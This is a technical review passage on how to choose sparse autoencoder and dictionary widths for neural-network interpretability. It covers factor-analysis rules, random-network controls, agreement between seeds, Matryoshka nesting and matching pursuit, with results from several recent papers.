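An ordinary sparsity penalty charges for activations and doesn't care how many different atoms produce them. Zhao, Tang and Li (2026), in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, add a charge for using an atom at all. Their loss is

squared error + λ₁ × (sum of all activations) + λ₂ × (sum of each atom's largest activation)

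Each atom adds to the last term only once, however many inputs use it. An atom that is equally active on 1,000 inputs therefore adds a thousandth as much per unit of activation as one that is active on a single input. Training pushes the activations of rarely used atoms to zero.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on patches of small photographs, starting with 128 atoms. They counted an atom as active if its largest activation exceeded a threshold calculated from the data. With 2,000 training patches, their method used 19 atoms, with an error of 0.099. A common SAE design used 61 atoms, with an error of 0.104, and K-SVD, an older dictionary method, used 20, with an error of 0.152.

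The starting size may still matter. In Zhao and colleagues' probability model, the expected number of active atoms is proportional to the starting number. For a fixed threshold, it also rises towards that number as the dataset grows, because each atom has more chances to exceed the threshold. The penalty would also be risky for a language model. They regard atoms with weak or occasional activations as probable noise, but many of the latents researchers hope to gain from a wider SAE represent rare concepts.

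Using fewer atoms doesn't guarantee a shorter message either, because the message's length also depends on the activations and the remaining error. But *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025), an earlier study of the same penalty, takes the smaller number of atoms as a sign of a shorter description.

A dictionary with many atoms can still miss some of the true ones. *Dictionary learning* (2018) tested a method that adjusts the dictionary's size during training and merges atoms with a similarity above 0.7. On artificial data, the method often recovered the whole dictionary, but in one difficult setting it found 1.5 times too many atoms and only about half of the true ones.

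### Blocks instead of single directions

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) counted the parts of the description length that the formula for SAEs leaves out. They studied DINOv3, a vision model, using dictionaries whose units are blocks of several directions that become active together. Their total includes the bits needed to describe which blocks are active, the values inside them, the remaining error and the dictionary. They spread the dictionary's bits over all the data.

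The experiments covered three designs with 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, 8 to 64 of them active at a time, and 1 to 32 dimensions per block. A block with one dimension is close to an ordinary latent. Reconstruction improved with every increase in width, block size or number of active blocks, so it could not be used to identify a best setting.

To decide how much error to tolerate, they rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and measured how well simple classifiers could still use them. Classifying images and outlining objects hardly suffered as long as 80% of the variance remained, but estimating depth needed about 90%. The tolerable error, and therefore the description length, depends on the task.

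At the 80% level, the design with perpendicular directions inside each block had the shortest codes when blocks had two to four dimensions. Choosing 8 blocks out of 4,096 takes only 81 bits. If each block has three dimensions, an SAE with the same number of directions would have to choose 24 latents out of 12,288, which takes 247 bits. Larger blocks also leave less error but require sending more values.

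The best block size fell slightly as the dictionary widened, and it was between one and three for a design with fewer constraints. Fel and colleagues describe the minima as shallow and trust the general advantage of small blocks more than any exact size. They compared block sizes at each width but did not use description length to recommend a width.

Allowing blocks also changes what counts as one feature. In InceptionV1, an older vision model, some SAE latents each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues found a single block that covers all of these orientations, so many SAE features correspond to one feature in a dictionary of blocks.

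## Choosing width by random controls and agreement between runs

An SAE builder could also use random data to choose a width, as parallel analysis does to choose the number of factors. But counting eigenvalues wouldn't work, because the covariance matrix of d-dimensional activations has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, however many features the activations contain.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial activations that make this limit easy to see. They gave 3,200 features random directions in a 100-dimensional space. In one version, all the features are equally common and about 20 are present at a time. Random matrix theory implies that the 100 eigenvalues lie between about 0.68 and 1.39 times their average, with slightly fewer than half above it. The eigenvalue-greater-than-one rule would keep about 48 factors, and so would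 parallel analysis on the full matrix with a very large sample. With 6,400 features, the eigenvalues would be closer together, but both rules would still keep about 48.

The rules estimate how many dimensions stand out from the rest. If all the features lay in a 30-dimensional subspace, an eigenvalue rule could find the 30 dimensions, but we couldn't use it to determine whether the subspace contained 30 features or 3,000.

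### Factor rules applied to embeddings

The rules can still be useful on a language model's output if the question is about dimensions. *semanticfa* (Yanitski and Westbury, 2026) describes a software package that factor-analyses questionnaires nobody has answered. A language model turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The package then treats the similarities between embeddings as if they were correlations between answers.

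Their example is a 50-item personality questionnaire written to measure five traits. The embeddings have 4,096 dimensions each, and the package applies five rules:

| Rule | Number of factors |
|---|---|
| Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Exploratory graph analysis, which counts groups of closely connected items | 5 |
| Eigenvalue greater than one | 6 |
| Empirical Kaiser criterion | 6 |
| Total entropy fit index, which measures how cleanly the factors divide the items | 2 |

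Five and six factors are tied, and the package breaks ties by taking the smaller number. There are also five traits, but the factors do not match them. One factor groups ten items from four traits, such as "I don't talk a lot" and "I am not interested in abstract ideas", apparently because they all describe the absence of something.

Parallel analysis here compares the real embeddings with random ones, so the number of dimensions takes the place of the number of people. With 50 items and 4,096 dimensions, the formula (1 + √(p/n))² gives a first threshold of 1.23, which matches the value Yanitski and Westbury report. A smaller model from the same family has 1,024 dimensions and a first threshold of 1.50. Parallel analysis kept three factors for that model because the fourth eigenvalue, 1.370, was just below its threshold of 1.372. The same eigenvalue would have passed easily with the thresholds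 for 4,096 dimensions. The number of factors kept therefore depends partly on the length of the embeddings, which has nothing to do with the questionnaire.

The random embeddings are also too different from real ones to be a demanding comparison. Their similarities are close to zero, while those between the real items are all above 0.39 because sentences of this kind have a lot in common. The first eigenvalue is therefore 29.63 out of a total of 50, which creates the shadowing problem again. Allowing for the first factor, as the empirical Kaiser criterion does, would lower the second threshold to about 0.51, and at least ten eigenvalues would pass if the criterion didn't set a minimum threshold of 1.

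### What "random" should mean for an SAE

A parallel analysis for SAEs would need a different statistic and a suitable kind of random data. Horn's uncorrelated data would be too easy a comparison for an SAE, because nobody doubts that the dimensions of a layer are correlated. Better controls keep more of the real data and remove only the structure in question:

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes |
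|---|---|---|
| Normally distributed vectors with the covariance of the real activations | All the eigenvalues | Sparse features |
| Activations of a network with random weights | The text and the network's design | Everything the network learned |
| Real activations, with an SAE whose latents have fixed random directions | The activations and a trained encoder | Directions learned by the SAE |

The matched vectors would be a direct test of superposition, because every eigenvalue rule would give the same number of factors for them as for the real activations. If an SAE reconstructed both equally well, its accuracy would not be evidence of sparse features.

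In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested the second control on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on copies with random weights. Another language model then wrote an explanation of each sampled latent, and they measured how well the explanation predicted which words activated the latent.

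In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell nearly to chance only when Heap and colleagues fed a trained network random noise in place of words, with new noise each time a word occurred. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

A random network can get high scores because it can pass on the sparsity of words in its input, where any given word is absent from most positions. A latent that responds to one word in such a network is easy to explain and describes the activations correctly, but it isn't something the network learned. Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct words activated each latent. Latents of the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words at every layer, while those of the trained networks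 responded to a wider range in later layers.

They repeated the comparison on Pythia-160M with 16 to 128 times as many latents as dimensions, or roughly 12,000 to 98,000 latents, and reached the same conclusion at every width. The explanation scores therefore don't indicate a width above which latents stop reflecting learning.

### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues tried the third control on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. Their SAEs for Gemma had 73,728 latents, 32 per dimension. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values. In another, called soft-frozen, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. In a third, they fixed the encoder instead, so training could change the decoder directions and activation thresholds but not the pattern each latent responded to. They drew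 some of the random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so more of them pointed where the activations vary most.

They compared these SAEs with fully trained ones on four tests. Two of the tests come from *SAEBench*. Sparse probing picks the latents whose activity differs most between two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and checks how well a simple classifier can use them to tell the two apart. The editing test checks whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others, for example making a model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

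| Test | Random controls | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Explanation score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The differences are small, so good scores on these tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. But the soft-frozen control allows more learning than its name suggests. A latent that starts at right angles to a feature can move until its direction is 0.8 times its original direction plus 0.6 times the feature, which gives it a similarity of 0.6 to the feature. The best of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would reach only about 0.1. The fully fixed decoder is a stricter control, though the encoder can still learn when each latent should activate.

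The artificial data with 3,200 features support the same warning without this difficulty. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, both matching the data. Three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one of them recovered three. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents on every input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common features. An SAE with the correct width and L0 can therefore explain an acceptable share of the variance and still miss almost all of the features.

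None of these controls gives a threshold for width. They compare the average scores of whole dictionaries, whereas parallel analysis tests eigenvalues one at a time in order of size, and latents have no such order. A closer equivalent would widen one SAE on the real data and another on the control data in equal steps, and stop when a step reduced the real error no more than the control error. The result would still depend on the choice of control. If the control were a random network, extra latents could keep lowering its error by covering rarer words, so the analyst might stop before adding latents for rare words that the trained network does use.

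### Factors that recur in a second sample

Another approach is to repeat the analysis and keep the results that recur. For factor analysis, Everett proposed in 1983 splitting the sample in half, extracting the same number of factors from each half, and checking whether the factors match. The analyst tries several numbers of factors and prefers the largest at which every factor closely matches one in the other half. A factor that fits chance correlations in one half should have no match, because the other half has different chance correlations.

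SAE researchers usually train several SAEs on the same activations instead of splitting the data. Each run uses a different seed, the number that determines the SAE's random starting weights. SAE training can end in many different solutions depending on those weights, whereas the fit of a factor model rarely depends much on its starting values.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They paired the latents one to one to maximize their average similarity, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

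They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched latents could still be explained well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest latent in another run responded to small groups of characters inside longer words.

### Agreement at different widths

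Within Pythia, Paulo and Belrose found that the share of matching latents fell as the SAEs became wider and as L0 increased, and rose with longer training. A rule that maximised the share would therefore choose the narrowest SAE they tried.

Extra latents may still be useful when the share that matches between runs falls. In an SAE with 32,768 latents, 42% is about 13,800 latents, more than an SAE with 8,192 latents has in total. Wider SAEs also add latents for rarer features, and rare latents agree less between runs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, measured this for SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M. Matched pairs that activated less than about twice per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most active pairs and about 0.80 overall.

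That average and the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found for the same model can both be right, because they measure different things. An average similarity of 0.80 is possible even if many pairs fall below 0.7. Song and colleagues also used narrower SAEs on a different part of the network, and chose the training settings that gave the most agreement.

They argue that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs. Their experiments with TopK SAEs on artificial data come closest to a rule for width:

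| True features | Latents | Agreement between runs | Agreement with the true features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | about 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 80 | 160 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Agreement between runs is highest when the width is correct and lower when the SAE is too wide or too narrow. With too many latents, several can match one feature about equally well, and different runs learn different ones. With too few, each run has to leave out or merge features.

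If this pattern held in general, a researcher could train a few SAEs at each width and choose the width with the most agreement. But the three rows come from separate experiments with different numbers of features, and the first also had fewer features active at once, so they don't show a peak for any single data set. On Pythia, the reported agreement only declined. Song and colleagues give a reason why a language model may not have a peak. In another of their experiments, some groups of features were much more common than others, and the common groups took up more than their share of the latents. This means the same SAE can be too wide for common features and too narrow for rare ones.

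Another rule would be to count the latents that recur across runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. At an L0 of 64, 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had one in at most 5%. Counting the first group would give about 8,600 latents, compared with about 10,100 at an L0 of 32 and 8,200 at 80, so the count depends on L0. It also depends on the similarity required for a match, and would rise if latents had to recur in only half of the runs.

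Gerasimov and colleagues used recurrence between runs to improve a dictionary whose width they had chosen in advance. They pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable latents.

### Unstable latents in a stable space

The latents that don't recur are not simply noise, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that those from one run span much the same part of the space as those from another, even though the individual directions differ. To see how this could happen, they made artificial data in 32 dimensions with 100 features. Eighty had directions spread over the whole space, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the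 time, because many different sets of directions can describe a plane.

The same situation arises in factor analysis, where the space is fixed but the axes can be rotated. An eigenvalue rule could in principle detect that the plane is two-dimensional, but neither that rule nor agreement between runs could find the 20 features in the plane.

Unstable latents also matter less in GPT-2. They activate less often, so the comparison removed four times as many of them as stable ones. Removing the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. A "substring" was mentioned in 39% of the explanations of unstable latents, against 11% for stable ones. Many unstable latents responded to fragments such as "Tor" or "wr" at the start of a word.

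Gerasimov and colleagues combined this test with a random control by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although the latents could still have high explanation scores. Agreement between runs therefore detects a difference between trained and random models that explanation scores can miss.

### A removable cause of disagreement

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models the most important latents were less likely than others to recur between runs. They measured a latent's importance by how much the language model's predictions worsened when they set it to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

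The cause is a few extremely large activation values, which can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variance along its first principal component. An SAE can reconstruct that component with one latent pointing along it, or with two latents at 60 degrees to it on opposite sides, each as active as the single latent would have been. The two latents' contributions along the component add up to the right value, and their perpendicular parts cancel. TopK SAEs have no penalty on the size of activations, so both solutions are equally good, and the perpendicular directions can differ in every run. Removing one of the two latents leaves the other's perpendicular part uncancelled, which does a lot of damage and makes the removed latent look important.

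Delisle and Tan subtracted the first principal component from the activations before training and added it back to the SAE's output. The share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 5.5% to 73% in GPT-2 and from 6% to 99.5% in Qwen 2.5 7B. A mild penalty on activation size had a similar effect in GPT-2, with almost no change in L0 or error. Doubling the width did not help, because about as many latents still rebuilt the component.

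The repair mainly affects the top of the ranking. The latents that rebuild the dominant component make up only about 1% of those that activate. In GPT-2, 47% of all live latents recurred before the repair and 44% after it, so most of the disagreement between runs has another cause.

The same component can distort a comparison of widths by reconstruction error. An SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the first component. A researcher who plotted total error against width could therefore miss large differences in how well the SAEs reconstruct the other components.

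### Why a latent can recur and still be an artefact

Agreement between runs shows that the training procedure keeps reaching the same answer, but that answer may be wrong. The single latent that mixed "animal" with some "dog" has the lowest loss, so every run should find it. The same is true of absorbed latents. In factor analysis, a factor made of three near-identical questions would recur in both halves of any large sample.

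Stronger penalties can also raise agreement by leaving less room for different solutions. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan increased the penalty on activation size until 93% of latents recurred, up from 63%. By then L0 had fallen from 64 to about 8 and the dictionary was much less accurate, with the unexplained share of the variance outside the first component up from 23% to 54%.

Runs may agree because they started from the same initial values. Google's *Gemma Scope* team told Paulo and Belrose that it used the same seed for every SAE in the collection. Korznikov and colleagues observed that decoder directions tend to stay near their starting values during training, so matches between those SAEs may be partly due to their shared initialization.

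Different seeds remove that problem, but the runs still share their training text. If the text contains the same legal notice thousands of times, every run may produce latents for it. Training the SAEs on separate samples of text would be closer to Everett's split halves and would expose latents that depend on one sample. It would not expose the mixed "animal" latent, because the relation between dogs and animals is the same in both samples.

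## Choosing width by task, or keeping several widths at once

The usual advice of training SAEs at several widths and evaluating each one is costly, according to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. It treats width as a setting to tune for a purpose. Different purposes can favour different widths even when the features are known. In the earlier example, 30% of inputs contain an animal that isn't a dog, and 10% contain a dog. A single latent mixes some "dog" into "animal", while with two latents, the "animal" latent stays off for dogs. The F1 scores below treat a latent as a detector that is either on or off, and use the better latent for each concept:

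| | One latent | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.07 | 0 |
| F1 for "animal" | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| F1 for "dog" | 0.40 | 1.00 |

A researcher looking for animals should use the narrower SAE, and one looking for dogs should use the wider one.

### How scores change with width

*SAEBench* reports the same kind of conflict in language models. Its main experiments cover more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, each with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Karvonen, Rager and their co-authors also tested *Gemma Scope* SAEs with up to a million latents. The last column of the table describes most designs. Its entry for editing comes from a later study discussed below.

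| Measure | What a good score means | Effect of more latents |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The language model still predicts text well when it uses the reconstruction | Better |
| Explanation score | A written explanation predicts when a latent activates | Better |
| Absorption | General latents have few gaps | Worse |
| Spurious correlation removal | Removing a few latents removes an unwanted concept | Worse |
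| Targeted probe perturbation | Removing a few latents affects one concept and not others | Worse in *Gemma Scope* |
| Sparse probing | One latent detects a concept | Little change |
| Editing | Changing latents alters one fact and not others | Little change |
| Unlearning | Suppressing latents removes knowledge of one subject only | Varies with the layer |

The test for spurious correlations starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it learns gender as well as profession. Researchers remove the latents most closely connected with gender, usually 20, and test the classifier on biographies without this pattern. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 74%, and a classifier trained on profession alone reaches 95%, the score is (74 − 60)/(95 − 60), or 0.40.

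A wider SAE may score lower simply because removing 20 latents takes away a smaller share of it. Karvonen and colleagues tried removing between 5 and 500 latents. Most designs still did worse at the larger width, so the fixed number of removed latents doesn't fully explain the decline. They suspect that splitting and absorption spread each concept over more latents.

They trained every width on the same 500 million tokens, which may leave the widest SAEs less fully trained. Training length can change the scores considerably. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one set of SAEs for Pythia-160M scored 0.89 for avoiding absorption after 5 million tokens and 0.81 after 50 million. If longer training also increases absorption in very wide SAEs, then training every width on the same number of tokens gives the widest ones better scores on this measure than they would get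 after full training.

The best width also depends on the design of the SAE. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs with about 16,000 to 524,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. As width increased, scores for sparse probing and editing largely levelled off in the existing designs. They kept improving in a new design that replaces the encoder with repeated calculations, so that latents with overlapping directions compete to explain each input. A plateau in the existing designs therefore doesn't mean that there are no more useful features to find in the network.

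Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine the measures into one score, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary. Some measures are also less informative than others. Explanation scores are nearly the same for trained and random networks, so a small gain in them is a poor reason to choose a wider SAE.

The full set of tests takes about 110 minutes for one SAE with 16,000 latents on a single consumer graphics card. Testing 18 SAEs, with three widths at six levels of sparsity, would take about a day and a half, including preparation. Training them takes additional compute, which increases with width.

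### An example from medical imaging

*Med-SegLens* compared sparse autoencoders with 8, 16 and 32 times as many latents as dimensions, for models that outline brain tumours. It chose a factor of 16 based on reconstruction error, explained variance and the share of dead latents on scans of adults, and also considered how specific the latents were.

The main aim was to compare models trained on different groups of patients and correct their errors. 58.9% of latents matched between the models for adults and children. Changing latents for edema, a type of swelling, raised the adult model's accuracy at outlining edema in children from 39.4% to 74.2%. The paper gives these results only for a factor of 16.

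The criterion for choosing the width therefore covered neither purpose of the SAEs. A different width might have given a different share of matching latents, since Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs agreed less between runs. Training two SAEs on the same patients with different seeds would give a baseline. If only 60% of their latents matched, the 58.9% match between adults and children would suggest almost no difference between the groups. Repeating the corrections at factors of 8 and 32 would show whether they depend on the chosen dictionary.

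### Choosing the dictionary that suits a hypothesis

Trying several widths gives a researcher several chances to find what they expected. If a test had a 5% chance of a false positive on any one SAE, the chance of at least one false positive across 18 independent SAEs would be about 60%. SAEs trained on the same activations are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

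Even a single wide dictionary gives a researcher many latents to choose from. Suppose a researcher labels 100 texts as honest or deceptive and looks for the latent that correlates best with the labels. If the latents were independent of each other and unrelated to honesty, the best correlation would typically be about 0.39 among 16,000 latents and 0.47 among a million. The wider SAE would appear to have the better "deception latent" by chance alone.

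One remedy is to choose the width on some tasks and report results on others. The sparse-probing test in *SAEBench* has 35 tasks from five datasets, so a researcher could choose the width on three datasets and test it on the other two. Splitting the tasks at random would be less convincing, because several of them classify the same biographies by profession.

Reporting several widths is another safeguard. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) ranks the effects of script, wording, language and meaning on SAEs for Gemma 3 27B. The main analysis uses about 16,000 latents, and repeating it with 262,000 gave almost the same ranking at every layer. The method of combining latents across a whole text mattered more. Taking each latent's highest activation pushed nearly all the measurements close to their maximum, so they no longer separated the conditions clearly. A conclusion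 can therefore hold at several widths and still depend on another part of the method.

Neither remedy helps much if the researcher is looking for features nobody has thought of, because no labelled task exists for choosing the width. If such a task does exist, an SAE may not be the best tool, since Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several of their tasks. Choosing by task is most useful when the researcher can test an SAE on known concepts but wants to use it to find others, and this assumes that the best width is similar for both.

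### Factors at several levels

Factor analysts can keep more than one level of detail by factoring the correlations between their factors. Suppose a questionnaire measures anxiety, depression and anger, and each pair of these factors correlates at 0.6. A higher-order factor, which a psychologist might call negative emotion, can explain all three correlations if each factor has a loading of 0.77 on it, because 0.77 × 0.77 is about 0.6. A question with a loading of 0.7 on anxiety then has an indirect loading of 0.7 × 0.77, or about 0.54, on negative emotion.

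The analyst still has to choose how many factors to keep at both the lower and higher levels. If they keep only two lower-level factors, there is just one correlation to explain, and many pairs of higher-order loadings would fit it equally well.

In 2006, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg described a top-down method. The analyst extracts one component, then starts again with two, then three, and so on, rotating each solution. They calculate every person's score on every component and correlate the scores at adjacent levels. A high correlation means a component has continued almost unchanged, while moderate correlations with two components at the next level often mean it has split.

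In the earlier example of two factors correlated at 0.8, with three variables each, the single general component would correlate at 0.71 with each of the two rotated components. The squares of these correlations add to 1, so the two scores together determine the general score exactly. With principal components and orthogonal rotation, every new level keeps all the information in the previous one and adds one dimension, because the unrotated components at one level are all present at the next.

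Kristian Markon, Robert Krueger and David Watson published a personality hierarchy of this kind in 2005. At the second level, one broad dimension combined negative emotion with a lack of restraint, and another covered positive emotion. At the third level, the first dimension split into negative emotion and lack of restraint. At the fourth, lack of restraint split into a disagreeable form and an unconscientious one. At the fifth, positive emotion split into extraversion and openness, which gave the familiar five traits. A psychologist can report all five levels without claiming that personality has exactly two, three or five dimensions.

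The analyst still has to decide when to stop adding levels. Goldberg suggested stopping when a level includes a component on which no variable has its highest loading. That stopping point depends on the questionnaire, since adding a few similar questions can keep another component in the hierarchy. The correlations between levels also don't show that a broad trait causes the narrower ones. Even unrelated variables would produce a hierarchy, because the analyst can always extract one more component.

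Researchers can compare SAEs of different widths in much the same way, as the stitching experiments did. The Matryoshka paper describes another comparison, of SAEs with 30 to 10,000 latents trained on a small language model of children's stories. An interactive tool links latents at adjacent widths if they activate together. Some latents in the wider SAEs had links to several in the narrower ones, but the tool displays only the strongest link, which makes the trees look neater than they would with every link shown.

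### Matryoshka sparse autoencoders

A Matryoshka SAE puts several widths into one dictionary, like nested Russian dolls. The first few thousand latents have to reconstruct the activations by themselves, then a larger group that includes them has to do the same, and so on up to the full width. If M is the list of group sizes and x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the loss is

loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + α × (a term that helps to revive dead latents)

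where the sum is over every m in M. In the main experiments for *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, while those added last contribute only to the fifth. Training therefore puts pressure on the early latents to represent common, general features.

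The animal example shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the first level has only the "animal" latent and the second adds "dog". If "animal" stays off for dogs, the first level reconstructs nothing on those inputs and has a squared error of 2. If it stays on, the error is 1. Averaged over all inputs, absorption raises the first level's error from 0.1 to 0.2. Absorption will still occur if it improves sparsity enough to outweigh this increase.

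On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, the difference was large:

| | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average latents needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train. As the width rose from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, they improved or stayed about the same on almost every measure, although Karvonen and colleagues report a slight increase in absorption. A researcher using this design has less reason to choose a narrow SAE just to protect the general latents.

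The advantage is less clear elsewhere. On models trained to play board games, where researchers can list many of the relevant features, Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other designs at low L0 and slightly worse at high L0. Nesting also doesn't make the latents more repeatable. On Pythia-160M, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports between-run agreement of 0.67 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.78 for a similar design without nesting, both with 3,072 latents and an L0 of 32. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also warns that nesting does not guarantee the same features across runs or sparsity levels.

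Each inner level of a Matryoshka SAE is also worse than a separate SAE of the same size. When the researchers compared five nested levels with five standard SAEs of matching width and L0, the standard SAEs explained more variance. In a Matryoshka SAE, the same latents have to serve every level that includes them. Goldberg's method avoids this constraint because the analyst can rotate the components again at each level.

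### Hedging in the inner levels

The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow, so they are prone to feature hedging. Chanin and colleagues point out that nesting reduces absorption but increases hedging. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder, and absorption subtracts some of it. They therefore gave each level an adjustable weight in the loss, hoping that the two effects would cancel.

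The effect on hedging is easy to calculate for animals and dogs. Assume that there is no sparsity penalty, and that the second latent is active only on dogs and corrects whatever error the first leaves there. The second level then favours a pure "animal" latent, while the first favours a mixture. If the second level has a weight of 1, the best direction for the first latent is:

| Weight of the first level | "Animal" | "Dog" |
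|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

An even lower weight would make the latent purer. But with a sparsity penalty, keeping "animal" active on dogs would then bring little benefit, so absorption would return.

Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on one parent feature with three equally common children. A weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave almost perfect latents. They then made the children occur on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs. The best single weight was about 0.17, but the parent latent still included some of the most common child and activated too weakly on the rarest. One weight cannot balance both faults for every child. The SAE started from the correct solution and stayed near it during training, so this experiment doesn't show whether training could find that solution from a random start.

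Chanin and colleagues next trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with levels of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents, using ten seeds for each setting. Each level had a fixed fraction of the weight of the next larger one. The best weights, like the best width, depended on the measure. A fraction of about 0.75, which gives the smallest level a weight of 0.32 and the largest a weight of 1, did better than equal weights or no nesting on sparse probing, splitting and targeted probe perturbation, and absorption remained low. Putting more weight on the smaller levels worked better for removing spurious correlations. They had expected this measure to follow targeted probe perturbation and do not fully understand why it differed.

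### Matching pursuit

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) takes another approach to hierarchy, based on an older method called matching pursuit. The encoder picks the latent whose direction best matches the activation vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what is left for a set number of steps. After picking a latent for "animal", for example, it might pick one for what distinguishes a dog from other animals.

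The researchers tested the design on 20 artificial features, 11 parents and nine children. Standard SAEs merged children with their parents. A Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart but distorted the similarities among children of the same parent. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both kinds of relationship, but did worse when features at the same level were too similar.

Users of a matching-pursuit SAE can change the number of active latents after training, and extra steps never increase the reconstruction error. But they still have to choose the width before training, and in the main experiments it was 25 times the number of dimensions. The encoder also doesn't guarantee an efficient dictionary. In *Beyond SAEs*, matching-pursuit SAEs explained 96% of the variance in Pythia-160M, compared with 90% to 91% for the TopK and Matryoshka designs at the same L0, but 874 of their 3,072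 latents were duplicates.

### What remains to be chosen

A Matryoshka SAE lets a researcher use a narrow or wide dictionary after training only once, but the researcher has to choose the level sizes beforehand. Nesting protects a general latent from absorption only if a boundary separates it from more specific latents. If the smallest level has 2,048 latents and includes both "animal" and "dog", then every level includes both, and "dog" can absorb "animal" as it would in an ordinary SAE. Moving the first boundary to 128 might separate them, but a level that small would have more hedging.

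The Matryoshka researchers tested three, five and ten levels at a full width of 65,000 latents. Compared with five levels, three made the language model's predictions more accurate but increased absorption. Ten reduced absorption slightly but made the predictions and explanation scores clearly worse. In separate tests with 16,000 latents, drawing new level sizes at random during training worked about as well as fixed sizes, or slightly worse. The researchers concluded that the exact number of levels is not critical and that five is a reasonable compromise.

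Training an SAE at several widths at once still requires choosing those widths, though a poor choice may now do less harm. The largest width limits what the SAE can represent, and the smaller sizes influence which features remain general. A user who finds the full dictionary too detailed can work with a smaller level, but adding a latent for a rare concept that the largest level missed requires further training.
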